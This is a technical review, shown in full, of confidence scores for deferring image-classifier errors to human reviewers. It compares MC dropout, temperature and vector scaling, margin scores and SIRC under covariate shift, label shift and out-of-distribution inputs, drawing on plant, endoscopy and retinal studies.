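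Ensembles of separately trained networks give the second explanation some support. Bernhardt and colleagues used ensembles of three networks, which raised accuracy from 90.2% to 92.1% on CT images of organs and from 66.3% to 68.2% on kidney cells but did not consistently improve AUROC for detecting errors.

MC dropout is a weaker case because it hardly changed accuracy in the same study. Accuracy stayed at 90.2% for the CT images, rose from 66.3% to 66.4% for the kidney cells, and fell from 83.8% to 83.2% for the slides of colon tissue. Gu and Hopkins kept the predictions fixed, so better predictions can't explain the gains they found either.

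Averaging may produce those gains by giving a more accurate probability for the same prediction, so they do not prove that disagreement between passes matters. Suppose one pass gives the predicted class a probability of 0.95, but the average over 30 passes is 0.70, and predictions of this kind are right 70% of the time. Ranking by the average places the case correctly even if the system keeps no record of how much the passes differed. Gu and Hopkins found similar win rates for the mean and the variance, so the average alone may have been enough.

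The AURC figures from Bungert and colleagues allow a more direct check of whether disagreement between passes helps find errors. The entropy of the average output includes this disagreement, measured as mutual information, while the average entropy of the separate passes leaves it out. On the unshifted images, ranking by the average entropy instead changed AURC by at most 0.12 points. The ranking was slightly worse for cell microscopy, slightly better for lung nodules, and no different for the others. Both scores come from the same passes, so extra computation cannot account for the difference.

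This is evidence against a large benefit from disagreement between passes, at least on familiar images. It is not conclusive, because mutual information may have been too small in these networks to affect the ranking. A higher dropout rate might increase its effect.

An experiment could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time in a single network.

| Step | Prediction | Score | What the change tests |
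|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dropout off | MSP | starting point |
| 2 | dropout off | average probability of the predicted class | a better probability |
| 3 | highest average probability | that average probability | different predictions |
| 4 | as in step 3 | average probability and mutual information combined | disagreement |

For step 4, the developer would fit a small model on held-out data to predict whether the classifier is right from the average probability and the disagreement between passes. For a fair comparison, they would fit another model in the same way to the average probability alone. If selective risk on new cases falls at the intended coverage, disagreement adds information, unless the whole gain already appeared at step 2 or step 3.

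If the benefit of Monte Carlo dropout comes entirely from averaging, a developer could train one network to reproduce the averaged outputs and then run a single pass per case. This would no longer be a post-hoc method, but it could save most of the computation at run time. If disagreement between passes also helps find errors, a network that copies only the averages would lose that information, and the repeated passes might be worth the extra computation.

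### No three-way test with vector scaling

No study seems to rank MSP, MC dropout and vector scaling by how well they defer the same network's errors. The closest is *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (Laves, Ihler and colleagues, 2020). They combined the methods by rescaling the logits of every dropout pass before averaging, and tested networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Their vector scaling had a multiplier for each class but no offsets. They judged the results mainly by calibration error, so the experiment does not establish which method orders mistakes best.

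Temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence, even in a two-class network, if the system rescales each pass before averaging.

| Logit gaps in the two passes | Average probability at T = 1 | Average probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 4 and 0 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The second input ranks slightly higher at T = 1, but the first ranks well above it at T = 0.5, because sharpening does not change a pass that splits its probability evenly between the classes. The temperature therefore controls how heavily the average penalises disagreement between passes, and a developer could tune it for AURC instead of calibration.

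Without a joint test, we have to infer the three-way ranking from separate comparisons with MSP. Vector scaling raised AUROC for most of the networks that Le-Coz and colleagues tested. MC dropout has mostly produced small gains, ties or losses, and it takes many times the computation. Vector scaling is therefore the better method to try first when there are plenty of labelled examples per class. These results don't prove that it would do better on any given network, because the two sets of studies used different networks, data and measures, and many of the gains from vector scaling include the effect of changed predictions.

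## When the inputs change but the classes stay the same

Most of the comparisons so far tested a classifier on cases from the same source as its training data. After deployment, the inputs often change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or farmers photograph leaves in a field instead of on a laboratory bench. Researchers call this covariate shift if the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. It can harm deferral in three ways: the classifier may make more mistakes, the confidence score may rank those mistakes less well, and a threshold set on old data may keep the wrong share of cases.

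### What changes even with a perfect score

Accuracy and coverage can both fall even when nothing is wrong with the confidence score. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of clear images and 60% of blurred ones, and its confidence score for each image equals the matching probability. With a threshold of 0.8, the system keeps the clear images and defers the blurred ones. If clear images make up 80% of the old data but only 40% of the new, coverage falls from 80% to 40%, and the classifier's accuracy over all images falls from 88% to 74%.

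| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without deferral | 88% | 74% |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.8 | 80% | 40% |
| Selective risk at that threshold | 5% | 5% |
| Excess AURC | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| NAURC | 0.44 | 0.42 |

(The last two rows assume a very large test set and random order among tied images.)

Covariate shift doesn't change the true class probabilities of each input, so a score that equals them remains correct and selective risk stays at 5%. But staff who planned to review a fifth of the images now receive three fifths.

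*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a case in which a model answered 300 questions about videos from either 18 or 6 frames of each video. At the same threshold, selective risk was 9.4% with 18 frames and 9.3% with 6, but coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%.

Risk holds steady like this only if the score stays accurate on the new inputs. Training does little to make a network accurate on inputs unlike any in its training data.

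### How each score fails

Logits are weighted sums of the features in a network's last hidden layer, plus a constant for each class. Suppose a network with three classes gives a typical training image the logits 2, 0 and −2, which produce an MSP of 0.87. A new camera with harsher contrast might activate the same features three times as strongly. If we ignore the constants, the logits become 6, 0 and −6, and MSP rises to 0.998 even though the image differs from everything the network was trained on.

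The logit margin also triples, from 2 to 6. The centred p-norm score does not change, because it divides by the overall size of the logits. It therefore avoids the false increase, but it does not show that the image is unusual.

A temperature fitted on old data corrects the network's average overconfidence on that data. If confidence exceeds accuracy by 5 percentage points on the old images and by 30 on the new ones, the old temperature corrects far too little. Vector scaling can also adjust scores in the wrong direction. For example, a network might predict "fox" too often in woodland photographs, so the fit lowers the fox offset to compensate. If the new photographs come from cities, where the network doesn't make this mistake, the lower offset causes it to miss foxes.

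Monte Carlo dropout detects predictions that depend on a few features, but it can miss an error that many features share. Suppose a two-class model has 100 features that respond to the background of a photograph, and each adds 0.06 to the logit gap in favour of the wrong class, for a total gap of 6. With a dropout rate of 0.2, each pass removes about 20 of these features and scales up the rest to compensate. The gap then has a standard deviation of only 0.3 between passes, so nearly every pass gives the wrong class a probability above 0.99. If one feature supplied the whole gap, about a fifth of the passes would drop it and give each class a probability of 0.5, so the passes would clearly disagree.

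### When the class frequencies change

A disease may become more common although patients with it look the same as before. This is not covariate shift, because the probability of disease given a particular scan changes. Researchers call it label shift. If π is the share of patients with the disease, Bayes' rule gives

p(disease | x) / p(healthy | x) = [p(x | disease) / p(x | healthy)] × [π / (1 − π)]

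On a logarithmic scale, the last factor becomes an added term, log(π / (1 − π)). This term is −2.2 when 10% of patients have the disease and 0 when 50% do, so an increase in prevalence from 10% to 50% adds about 2.2 to every patient's log-odds of disease.

The offsets in vector scaling contain the old value of this term, because the fit makes the probabilities for each class add up to the number of held-out cases in that class. Suppose the fit used data with 10% disease, and the system gives a new patient a 0.10 probability of disease. It reports "healthy" with a confidence of 0.90, which passes a threshold of 0.8. At the new frequency the odds of disease are nine times higher, so the true probability of disease is 0.5, and the system acts on a prediction that is as likely to be wrong as right.

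Predictions of disease have the opposite problem. A patient with a reported probability of 0.75 now has a true probability of 0.96, but the system still defers the case. A single new threshold cannot correct both errors, because predictions of disease need a looser threshold and predictions of the other class need a stricter one.

MSP and temperature scaling have the same weakness, because the network learned the old class frequencies during training. A developer can correct this by adding log(new frequency / old frequency) to the logit of each class. Here that is 1.61 for disease and −0.59 for healthy, a difference of 2.2. The correction requires an estimate of the new frequencies, but no labels for individual patients. It is exact only if the original probabilities were right and the appearance of each class has not changed.

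### Tests on corrupted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of confidence methods on shifted data. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. The methods included MSP, temperature scaling, MC dropout and ensembles of ten networks.

Temperature scaling gave a low ECE under slight distortion. Its ECE rose considerably as the distortion increased, though it still improved on plain MSP. Dropout and ensembles tended to do better, and ensembles were best under strong distortion. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not bring this benefit under medium or strong distortion, so the advantage of ensembles did not come from size alone. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the gain.

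This is good evidence that calibration on old data does not carry over to new data. The evidence on deferral is weaker. Ovadia and colleagues found that dropout and ensembles were more accurate on predictions above high confidence thresholds, but they did not compare the methods at equal coverage.

Cattelan and Silva tested deferral directly. They tuned their corrections on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied them unchanged to two sets of shifted images: ImageNet-C, which has 15 types of corruption at five levels, and ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by the original procedure. The table shows how many images a ResNet-50 could keep while matching its original accuracy of 80.8%.

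| | ImageNet-C, level 2 | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without deferral | 58.9% | 69.8% |
| Coverage with MSP | 52.3% | 76.2% |
| Coverage with temperature tuned for AURC | 55.9% | 76.2% |
| Coverage with p-norm score | 58.6% | 78.7% |
| Coverage with a hindsight ordering | 72.9% | 86.3% |

The last row shows the highest coverage any ordering could achieve, which is the accuracy divided by 80.8%. On the corrupted images, the fall in accuracy alone reduces coverage by 27 percentage points. MSP loses another 21 points through imperfect ordering, and the p-norm score recovers 6 of them, or about 2,800 of the 45,000 test images. The tuned temperature recovers about half as much on the corrupted images and nothing on ImageNetV2.

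An operator could achieve these coverages only with the right threshold, and finding it takes labelled images from the new source. On the original photographs the network meets the target without deferring anything. An operator who kept that setting for the corrupted images would defer none of them and get 58.9% accuracy.

### Does the ordering worsen more than accuracy predicts?

Cattelan and Silva also compared how well confidence scores ranked errors on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 for all 84 of their networks, using the p-norm score where it helped. NAURC was worse on ImageNetV2 for every network, and the size of the change correlated at 0.98 with the original NAURC. They attribute this to the fall in accuracy. Less accurate networks tend to have a worse NAURC even without a shift in the images, and the results on ImageNetV2 follow the same trend, as do those for six networks tested on ImageNet-C.

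Rabanser and Papernot are more pessimistic. They tested classifiers on artificial data shaped like two crescents, which they sheared, rotated or moved. They also used CIFAR-10C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, and Camelyon17, a cancer detection task whose test images come from a different hospital. As the shift grew stronger, accuracy on the kept cases fell further below what the hindsight ordering would achieve. They conclude that deferral no longer isolates the easy inputs and that the classifiers become confidently wrong.

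A wider gap does not establish this, because the average gap is the excess AURC, which depends strongly on the error rate. In the example of clear and blurred images, excess AURC nearly doubled even though the score was the best possible before and after the change. NAURC improved slightly. Rabanser and Papernot do not adjust for accuracy, so their curves are consistent with the ordering having worsened no more than would be expected from the change in accuracy.

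Even on that view, an operator still faces more errors and a confidence score that ranks them less well. Accuracy predicts how well the score ranks errors, but this helps mainly operators who can measure accuracy on the new data, which again requires labels. The trend also comes from ImageNet networks tested on blurred, noisy or newly collected photographs, and it may not extend to larger changes, such as the move from laboratory to field photographs of plants.

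### Likelihood ratios on shifted ImageNet sets

If shifted inputs mislead the logits, features from an earlier layer may help. Heng and Soh start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses. Applied to deferral, it gives the ratio

p(x | prediction right) / p(x | prediction wrong)

as the best score. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals η/(1 − η) times a constant, where η is the true chance that the prediction for x is right. It therefore ranks cases exactly as Chow's rule does. The contribution of the paper is a new way to estimate the ranking.

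One score uses nearest neighbours. The developer passes labelled training images through the network, stores their features, and separates the correctly classified images from the misclassified ones. For a new image, the score is the average log distance to the nearest misclassified examples minus the average log distance to the nearest correctly classified ones. An image at distance 2 from its correctly classified neighbours and 4 from its misclassified ones scores log 4 − log 2, or 0.69. Another version measures the distance to the average features of each class, adjusted for how spread out the features are. Both work best when combined with a score from the logits.

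The table gives NAURC for the same versions of CLIP and EVA as the earlier results on ordinary ImageNet. "Combined" means the logit margin plus the neighbour score for CLIP, and the logit margin plus the class-average score for EVA.

| Shifted images | CLIP: MSP | CLIP: margin | CLIP: combined | EVA: MSP | EVA: margin | EVA: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.521 | 0.250 | 0.190 | 0.266 | 0.168 | 0.158 |
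| Sketches | 0.524 | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.319 | 0.197 | 0.172 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.328 | 0.226 | 0.175 | 0.215 | 0.163 | 0.143 |

Averaged over all the image sets, including ordinary ImageNet, the combination lowered NAURC from 0.387 to 0.163 for CLIP and from 0.264 to 0.157 for EVA. The margin alone, which takes less computation, supplied more than four fifths of each improvement, and the features added a smaller gain beyond the logits. On shifted Amazon reviews, the margin was slightly worse than MSP (0.410 against 0.401), and the best combination reached only 0.387.

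Each test set mixed the shifted images with ordinary ones. This probably explains why CLIP's NAURC with MSP was better on the ImageNet-C mixture (0.328) than on ordinary ImageNet alone (0.542). If corrupted images as a group get lower confidence and are misclassified more often, separating the two sources improves MSP's NAURC. The figures may therefore be too favourable for a system whose inputs have all changed.

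The new scores also need labelled training images, including enough that the network misclassified. On ordinary ImageNet, using 10% of the images worked nearly as well as using all of them (NAURC of 0.200 versus 0.187). With 0.1%, or about one image per class, the neighbour combination was no better than the margin alone. A network that classifies almost all its training images correctly may have too few errors, and the developer would then need to use held-out data.

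### Plant disease from laboratory to field

Three studies from 2026 tested larger changes. In *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification*, Xiang, Shi and Zhu (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on laboratory photographs of single leaves against plain backgrounds and tested it on 2,081 leaf images cropped from field and internet photographs, with the same 21 classes. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 32.1%, but average confidence fell only from 99.8% to 79.8%.

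A threshold set to keep 80% of the laboratory images kept only 5.1% of the field images. Nearly all the laboratory predictions had a confidence close to 1, so the threshold was also close to 1, and few field images reached it. A model can therefore be overconfident on new data and still defer most of it.

Xiang and colleagues then set the threshold on about 200 labelled field images. This restored coverage, which averaged 80.9% on the remaining images, but 64.3% of the kept predictions were wrong, compared with 68% without deferral. Keeping only the more confident half lowered the error rate to 59%, whereas ranking every correct prediction above every wrong one would have lowered it to 36%. Entropy, the softmax margin and energy (a score based on the overall size of the logits), all computed from the same logits, did not help, with error rates between 64.4% and 65.5% at 80% coverage.

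Heat maps of the pixels that influenced the predictions suggest a reason. On laboratory images these pixels were on the diseased spots, but on field images they were mostly in the background. Logits that depend on the background contain little information about whether the diagnosis is right, and rescaling them cannot add more.

The result also shows that accuracy is a limited predictor of how well a score orders the images. On ImageNet-C at level 4, Cattelan and Silva's ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 38%, but with at least one of their scores, a quarter of the images could still be kept at 80.8% accuracy. When Xiang and colleagues set thresholds for an error rate of 5% to 15%, their system kept 0.3% of the field images and got 27% of those wrong. The 27% is based on only about five images per trial, but the difference in coverage is too large to be sampling error.

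Changing the network's features helped more than changing the score, but not enough. Recomputing the network's normalisation statistics on unlabelled field images, without changing the trained weights, raised accuracy to 34.3%. A linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, had an error rate of 52% at 80% coverage. Trying to make laboratory and field features indistinguishable lowered accuracy to 25.2%.

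### Endoscopy at new resolutions

Deferral worked better in endoscopy. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to separate normal from abnormal images of the digestive tract. The training and validation images all had the same resolution, while the 5,909 test images had different resolutions from those. The system averaged the five outputs and deferred the cases with the highest entropy.

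Keeping only the 25% of images with the highest confidence scores raised accuracy from 68.3% to 85.2% and balanced accuracy from 0.646 to 0.798. In this group, which no expert would check, the system correctly classified 98.5% of the normal images but only 61.1% of the abnormal ones, missing about two in five abnormalities. A clinic could use the system to set aside some clearly normal images only if it had another safeguard against these misses.

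Averaging five networks helped little. The area under the accuracy-coverage curve, where higher is better, was 0.786 with the ensemble and 0.779 with a single network's softmax confidence. The study did not test MC dropout.

The drop in performance also has more than one cause. The AUROC for detecting abnormality was 0.994 under a random split of the same dataset, against 0.723 at the new resolutions. But the resolution test left only 837 images for training and validation, compared with about 5,400 for the random split. Resolution may also correlate with the device or the body part. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues acknowledge both points and think the change in images was the larger factor.

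### Retinal photographs from another country

Temperature scaling had almost no effect in a test on diabetic eye disease. In *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026) trained small classifiers on the features of three existing networks to decide which patients need referral. The training photographs came from India and the external test photographs from France.

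| Source of features | AUROC for referral, India | AUROC, France | ECE in France after scaling | Change in ECE from scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP (medical images and text) | 0.985 | 0.915 | 0.109 | −0.004 |
| RETFound (retinal images) | 0.984 | 0.697 | 0.086 | +0.002 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (ordinary photographs) | 0.981 | 0.745 | 0.149 | −0.014 |

The fitted temperatures were between 1.02 and 1.28. The classifiers were already well calibrated on the Indian photographs, so there was little to correct, and the fit provided no information about errors on the French photographs. RETFound had the lowest ECE in France but also the worst AUROC.

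The share of photographs that needed referral fell from 40.6% in India to 26.2% in France. By the formula for label shift, this lowers the log-odds of referral by about 0.65. The required correction may be larger, because Poyrazer and colleagues weighted the training loss to give both classes equal influence. In theory, this trains a classifier for a population in which half the photographs need referral, and moving from 50% to 26.2% lowers the log-odds by about 1.0. Temperature scaling cannot lower the log-odds of every photograph by a fixed amount, as either correction requires.

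The change of camera and population probably mattered more than the changed frequencies, which on their own would lead to too many referrals. But when the classifiers instead had to grade the disease on a five-point scale, those using RETFound and EfficientNet-B0 tended to call diseased eyes healthy. The study did not test deferral.

### What recalibration on new data repairs

Recalibration works much better with labelled images from the new source. In the endoscopy study, a temperature of about 3, fitted on shifted images, lowered ECE from 0.172 to 0.036. Isotonic regression lowered it to 0.017, but its results varied more with the choice of calibration images. Over 20 random splits, the average ECE was 0.039 for temperature scaling and 0.025 for isotonic regression. The AUROC for abnormality stayed at about 0.72 with either method.

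With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change the risk-coverage curve, but it makes the threshold more meaningful. At a temperature of 3, an original confidence of 0.985 becomes 0.8 after recalibration. An operator who wants to act on predictions with at least an 80% chance of being right would set the threshold far too low with the original scores, at 0.8 instead of 0.985.

Recalibration helped less in the plant study. A temperature of 1.54, fitted on the labelled field images, lowered ECE from 0.476 to 0.365. The fit may have been incomplete, because average confidence was still 69% with an accuracy of 32%, and even the more confident half of predictions were mostly wrong. A higher temperature would probably have fitted the labels better, but it would not have solved the main problem, that right and wrong predictions had similar scores.

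An operator without labels can still correct the coverage. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a study of shadow detection in overhead images of different cities, recommends setting the threshold by coverage instead of fitting a temperature. To keep 80% of cases, the operator collects scores on unlabelled new inputs and sets the threshold at their 20th percentile. This controls how many cases go to reviewers but not how many of the kept predictions are wrong. In the plant study, the coverage was right but the error rate was 64%.

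Reweighting the old labelled data can sometimes give an estimate of the new error rate without new labels. In the example of clear and blurred images, the blurred share rose from 20% to 60%, so each old blurred image counts three times and each clear one counts half. The weighted accuracy is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%, which is the true accuracy on the new data. The method requires the old data to contain every kind of new input. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) bases its guarantees on a stricter version of this condition, which also limits how much more common any kind of input may become. Laboratory photographs with plain backgrounds meet neither condition, because no weighting can make them representative of leaves photographed in a field.

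## When an input belongs to none of the known classes

Unlike a blurred photograph of a cat, a photograph of a car has no correct class in a pet classifier. Any class it predicts for the car is wrong, so the system should always defer that input. Researchers usually call such inputs out-of-distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP for detecting both these inputs and errors, but the softmax always divides a total probability of one among the known classes, so it cannot assign any to "none of these".

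The softmax also discards information that might give a foreign input away.

| Photograph | Logits for cat, dog, rabbit | MSP | Logit margin | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9, 6, 5 | 0.94 | 3 | 9.07 |
| Car | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 3 | 4.07 |

Each of the car's logits is 5 lower than the cat's, but both inputs get the same MSP because it depends only on the gaps between logits. Temperature scaling, the logit margin and the centred p-norm also give both inputs the same score. Energy, log Σ exp(zₖ), and the largest logit are each 5 lower for the car. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* includes the largest logit in its benchmark because of an argument that the softmax cancels feature magnitudes useful for recognising new classes.

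Softmax outputs assume that the input belongs to a known class, so deferral by MSP can fail even when those outputs are exact. Suppose an animal has a 14% probability of being a cat, 1% of being a dog and 85% of being a species the network never learned. Its MSP is 0.14/0.15, or 0.93. Another animal has a 54% probability of being a cat, 36% of being a dog and 10% of being an unknown species, which gives an MSP of 0.60. MSP ranks the first prediction higher, although it has an 86% chance of being wrong and the second has a 46% chance. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) proves that deferral by MSP can be arbitrarily bad for this reason.

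### Why better detection can mean worse deferral

Many researchers have looked for scores that separate foreign inputs from familiar ones better than MSP does. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) found in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* that popular scores of this kind can make it harder to find errors on familiar inputs. Ensembles of separately trained networks did best at finding both foreign inputs and errors on familiar ones, but they are not post-hoc.

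Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain why a score that is better at detecting inputs from unknown classes can be worse for deferral. The usual detection test treats every input from a known class as one to accept, even if the network misclassifies it. Suppose correct predictions score 0.9, misclassified inputs from known classes 0.4 and inputs from unknown classes 0.5. Deferring everything below 0.6 leaves only the correct predictions, but the detection test penalises the score for ranking the misclassified inputs below those from unknown classes. A new score that raised the misclassified inputs to 0.8 would get a perfect result on the test, but the same threshold would then accept all of them.

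Energy behaves somewhat like this new score. Xia and Bouganis trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and used photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist as foreign inputs. Energy did better than MSP in the usual detection test. They then set each score's threshold to keep 95% of the correct predictions. Energy accepted 32% of the foreign images and MSP 33%, but energy accepted 70% of the errors and MSP only 52%. Most of energy's apparent advantage in the detection test came from giving higher scores to misclassified images.

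The softmax is trained to estimate how likely each known class is, so scores that depart from it tend to carry less information about errors. For example, a score can measure how familiar an image looks but not whether the network has confused two familiar breeds of dog.

### How SIRC combines two scores

Xia and Bouganis combine both kinds of score in a method called SIRC (softmax information retaining combination) to keep the strengths of each. The main score is MSP or entropy. The second score comes from the last hidden layer and tends to be low for foreign inputs. It can be the total size of the features or the negative of the residual, which is the length of the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of variation in the training data.

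The developer first computes the mean and standard deviation of the second score on familiar data. If u is the number of standard deviations by which a new input lies above that mean, the combined score with MSP is

SIRC = −(1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(−(u + 3)))

For a typical input, u is 0 and the second factor is 1.05, so the ranking is almost the same as with MSP. At five standard deviations below the mean, the factor is 8.4. A foreign image with an MSP of 0.95 then scores −0.42, the same as a typical image with an MSP of 0.60. The entropy version multiplies the entropy by the same factor. Neither version needs foreign examples for tuning.

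Xia and Bouganis tested the scores on nine sets of images from outside the known classes and averaged the results over five trained networks. The table shows how many wrong predictions and how many of these outside images were accepted when each score's threshold was set to keep 95% of the correct predictions. ViM is a detection score that combines energy with the residual.

| Score | Errors | Foreign images, average of nine sets | Closely related classes | Random noise |
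|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52% | 43% | 60% | 57% |
| Entropy | 54% | 38% | 58% | 52% |
| Energy | 70% | 35% | 69% | 29% |
| ViM | 78% | 38% | 80% | 0.3% |
| SIRC, MSP and residual | 52% | 35% | 60% | 11% |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 54% | 30% | 59% | 5% |

SIRC let through fewer foreign images than MSP on average, with little or no increase in errors. Performance barely fell even when the second score was useless. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual alone separated foreign images from correct predictions worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.38, but adding it to MSP lowered AUROC only from 0.958 to 0.955. The gain was small for classes closely related to the known ones, where it would matter most, and SIRC still let through about three in five of those images.

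Later tests of SIRC were less favourable. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) mixed familiar and foreign images and counted every accepted foreign image as an error. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, SIRC with MSP and feature size improved AURC slightly, from 0.203 to 0.199 for similar foreign images and from 0.368 to 0.355 for very different ones. With ImageNet and a vision transformer, it was slightly worse than MSP for both similar images (0.245 against 0.241) and very different ones (0.102 against 0.098).

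SIRC's second score ignores the predicted class, which Shin and Kim suggest may be a weakness. Their own combined score, which takes the class into account, matched or improved on MSP in 382 of 385 tests, but these tests used altered or unusual images of known classes, not images of unknown classes.

### The scale of the logits

In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun treat three sources of error together: familiar inputs, inputs from outside the known classes, and known classes whose appearance has changed. They reject softmax scores because the way these scores rank inputs depends on the scale of the logits, which temperature scaling adjusts. Researchers could therefore make MSP look better or worse by rescaling the logits, without changing any prediction.

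Liang, Peng and Sun show that rescaling a classifier's logits changes the risk-coverage curve for MSP. They use an optimal linear classifier on four overlapping clouds of points, one per class, and multiply its logits by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4. As the multiplier grows, the MSP curve approaches the curve for the logit margin.

Their own example has a natural scale, although they conclude that none exists. The clouds have a variance of 0.15 and centres at distance 1 from the origin, so multiplying the logits by 1/0.15, or about 6.7, turns the softmax outputs into the true class probabilities. MSP is then Chow's rule, which no score can beat on average. They tried four multipliers, all below this value. Their argument is therefore a good reason to tune the scale rather than abandon the softmax. With foreign inputs, though, no scale makes the softmax outputs correct.

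Their alternative is the margin, either the ordinary logit margin or the geometric margin. The geometric margin first divides each logit by the length of that class's weight vector, so it measures distance from a class boundary in feature space. They expect that for an input from an unknown class, no class will score clearly above the others, so the margin will be small. The car in the earlier example shows that this doesn't always happen.

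The next table gives their results for a mixture of 50,000 ImageNet photographs and 17,256 photographs that belong to none of the known classes. It shows selective risk averaged over coverages up to 10% and over all coverages.

| Network | MSP, up to 10% | Logit margin, up to 10% | MSP, all | Logit margin, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 13.1% | 1.0% | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| ConvNext | 5.9% | 0.6% | 11.4% | 11.8% |
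| ResNext | 7.4% | 0.6% | 12.9% | 12.8% |
| VOLO | 2.5% | 1.3% | 12.7% | 13.3% |

An operator who acts on only the most confident tenth of predictions would do much better with the margin than with MSP. Over all coverages the two scores perform similarly, and MSP is slightly ahead on ConvNext and VOLO. Much of the margin's advantage at low coverage is present even without inputs from unknown classes. On photographs from known classes alone, EVA's average risk up to 10% coverage was 3.2% with MSP and 0.16% with the margin. When EVA was tested on the mixture, SIRC did worse than MSP, with an average risk of 15.8% up to 10% coverage and 13.7% overall.

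Liang and colleagues also tested all three sources of error at once, and the margin did as well as MSP or better on most networks. But that test included 950,000 corrupted ImageNet photographs, so foreign images made up less than 2% of the total and the result is weak evidence about foreign inputs.

A score can detect foreign images well and still work poorly for deferral. In a further experiment, on a mixture of ImageNet and foreign images chosen to be difficult, ViM separated the two with an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.77 for the logit margin. Yet as the system deferred more cases, selective risk rose when it ranked them by ViM, whereas ranking by the margin lowered it.

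### Monte Carlo dropout and vector scaling

The most direct evidence on MC dropout comes from Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*. They tested 525 ImageNet classifiers at graded levels of difficulty, using classes from a larger version of ImageNet. They removed classes that overlap with known ones, such as "bear" when the network knows "brown bear". For each network, they sorted the remaining classes by how confidently it misjudged them. At the hardest level, detection was close to chance. Every network labelled more than half of the viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a known class they closely resemble.

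The entropy of the average output over thirty dropout passes detected inputs from unknown classes better than MSP did, though the gain shrank as the classes became harder to detect. Entropy from a single pass did nearly as well, so most of the gain came from using entropy rather than from averaging passes. With only two known classes, entropy and MSP rank inputs identically, so that part of the gain would disappear.

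These tests measured detection of new classes and counted misclassified familiar images among those to accept. In the companion survey of the same kind of classifiers, MC dropout with 30 passes ranked errors on familiar images worse than MSP did. MC dropout may therefore involve the same trade-off as energy, and its better detection does not show that it improves deferral on a mixture of familiar and new classes. It brought no consistent gain in *A Call to Reflect*, whose tests include new classes and count both kinds of mistake.

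There seems to be no direct evidence on vector scaling. Neither Li and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues tested it, and there is little reason to expect it to help much. The developer fits its weights and offsets on examples of known classes, which contain no information about unknown ones. Unequal weights do make the score depend on the overall level of the logits, but whether a higher level raises or lowers the score is arbitrary. In the cat and car example, a weight of 1.1 on the cat logit gives the cat photograph a confidence of 0.97 and the car 0.96. A weight of 0.9 gives the cat 0.86 and the car 0.91, so the system would defer the cat first.

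### How common and how costly foreign inputs are

The best rule for a mixture extends Chow's rule. Let m be the true probability of the most likely known class, assuming that the input is familiar. Let an ordinary error cost 1, a deferral d and an accepted foreign input f. If ρ is the share of foreign inputs, and r is how much more often this particular input would occur among foreign inputs than among familiar ones, the rule that Narasimhan and colleagues derive amounts to deferring when

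(1 − m) + (f − d) × r × ρ/(1 − ρ) > d

Without foreign inputs, the second term is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. Suppose an input has m = 0.9 and r = 2, with d = 0.2 and f = 1. If 5% of inputs are foreign, the left side is 0.18 and the system should keep the case. If 10% are foreign, it is 0.28 and the system should defer. With 5% foreign inputs but f = 3, it is 0.39 and the system should also defer. The right decision for the same prediction on the same image can therefore differ between clinics, depending on their share of foreign inputs and their value of f.

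*SCOD* (2024) reaches a rule of the same form and concludes that SIRC is not optimal. The formulas suggest that SIRC goes wrong by multiplying the existing doubt, 1 − MSP, whereas the best rule adds a penalty for looking foreign. Under SIRC, a foreign image with an MSP of 0.999 and a feature score five standard deviations below the mean gets the same score as a typical image with an MSP of 0.992, so the system will probably keep it. However, applying the better rule requires r, which nobody knows before the foreign inputs arrive. Narasimhan and colleagues replace r with an existing detection score, or train on a sample of mixed inputs.

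The error and acceptance rates from Xia and Bouganis's experiment show how much the share matters. For 1,000 familiar images, about 190 of which the network misclassifies, the scores would let through these numbers of mistakes, counting accepted foreign images:

| Score | No foreign images | 100 foreign images | 1,000 foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 99 | 142 | 532 |
| Energy | 133 | 168 | 486 |
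| ViM | 149 | 187 | 530 |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 103 | 133 | 403 |

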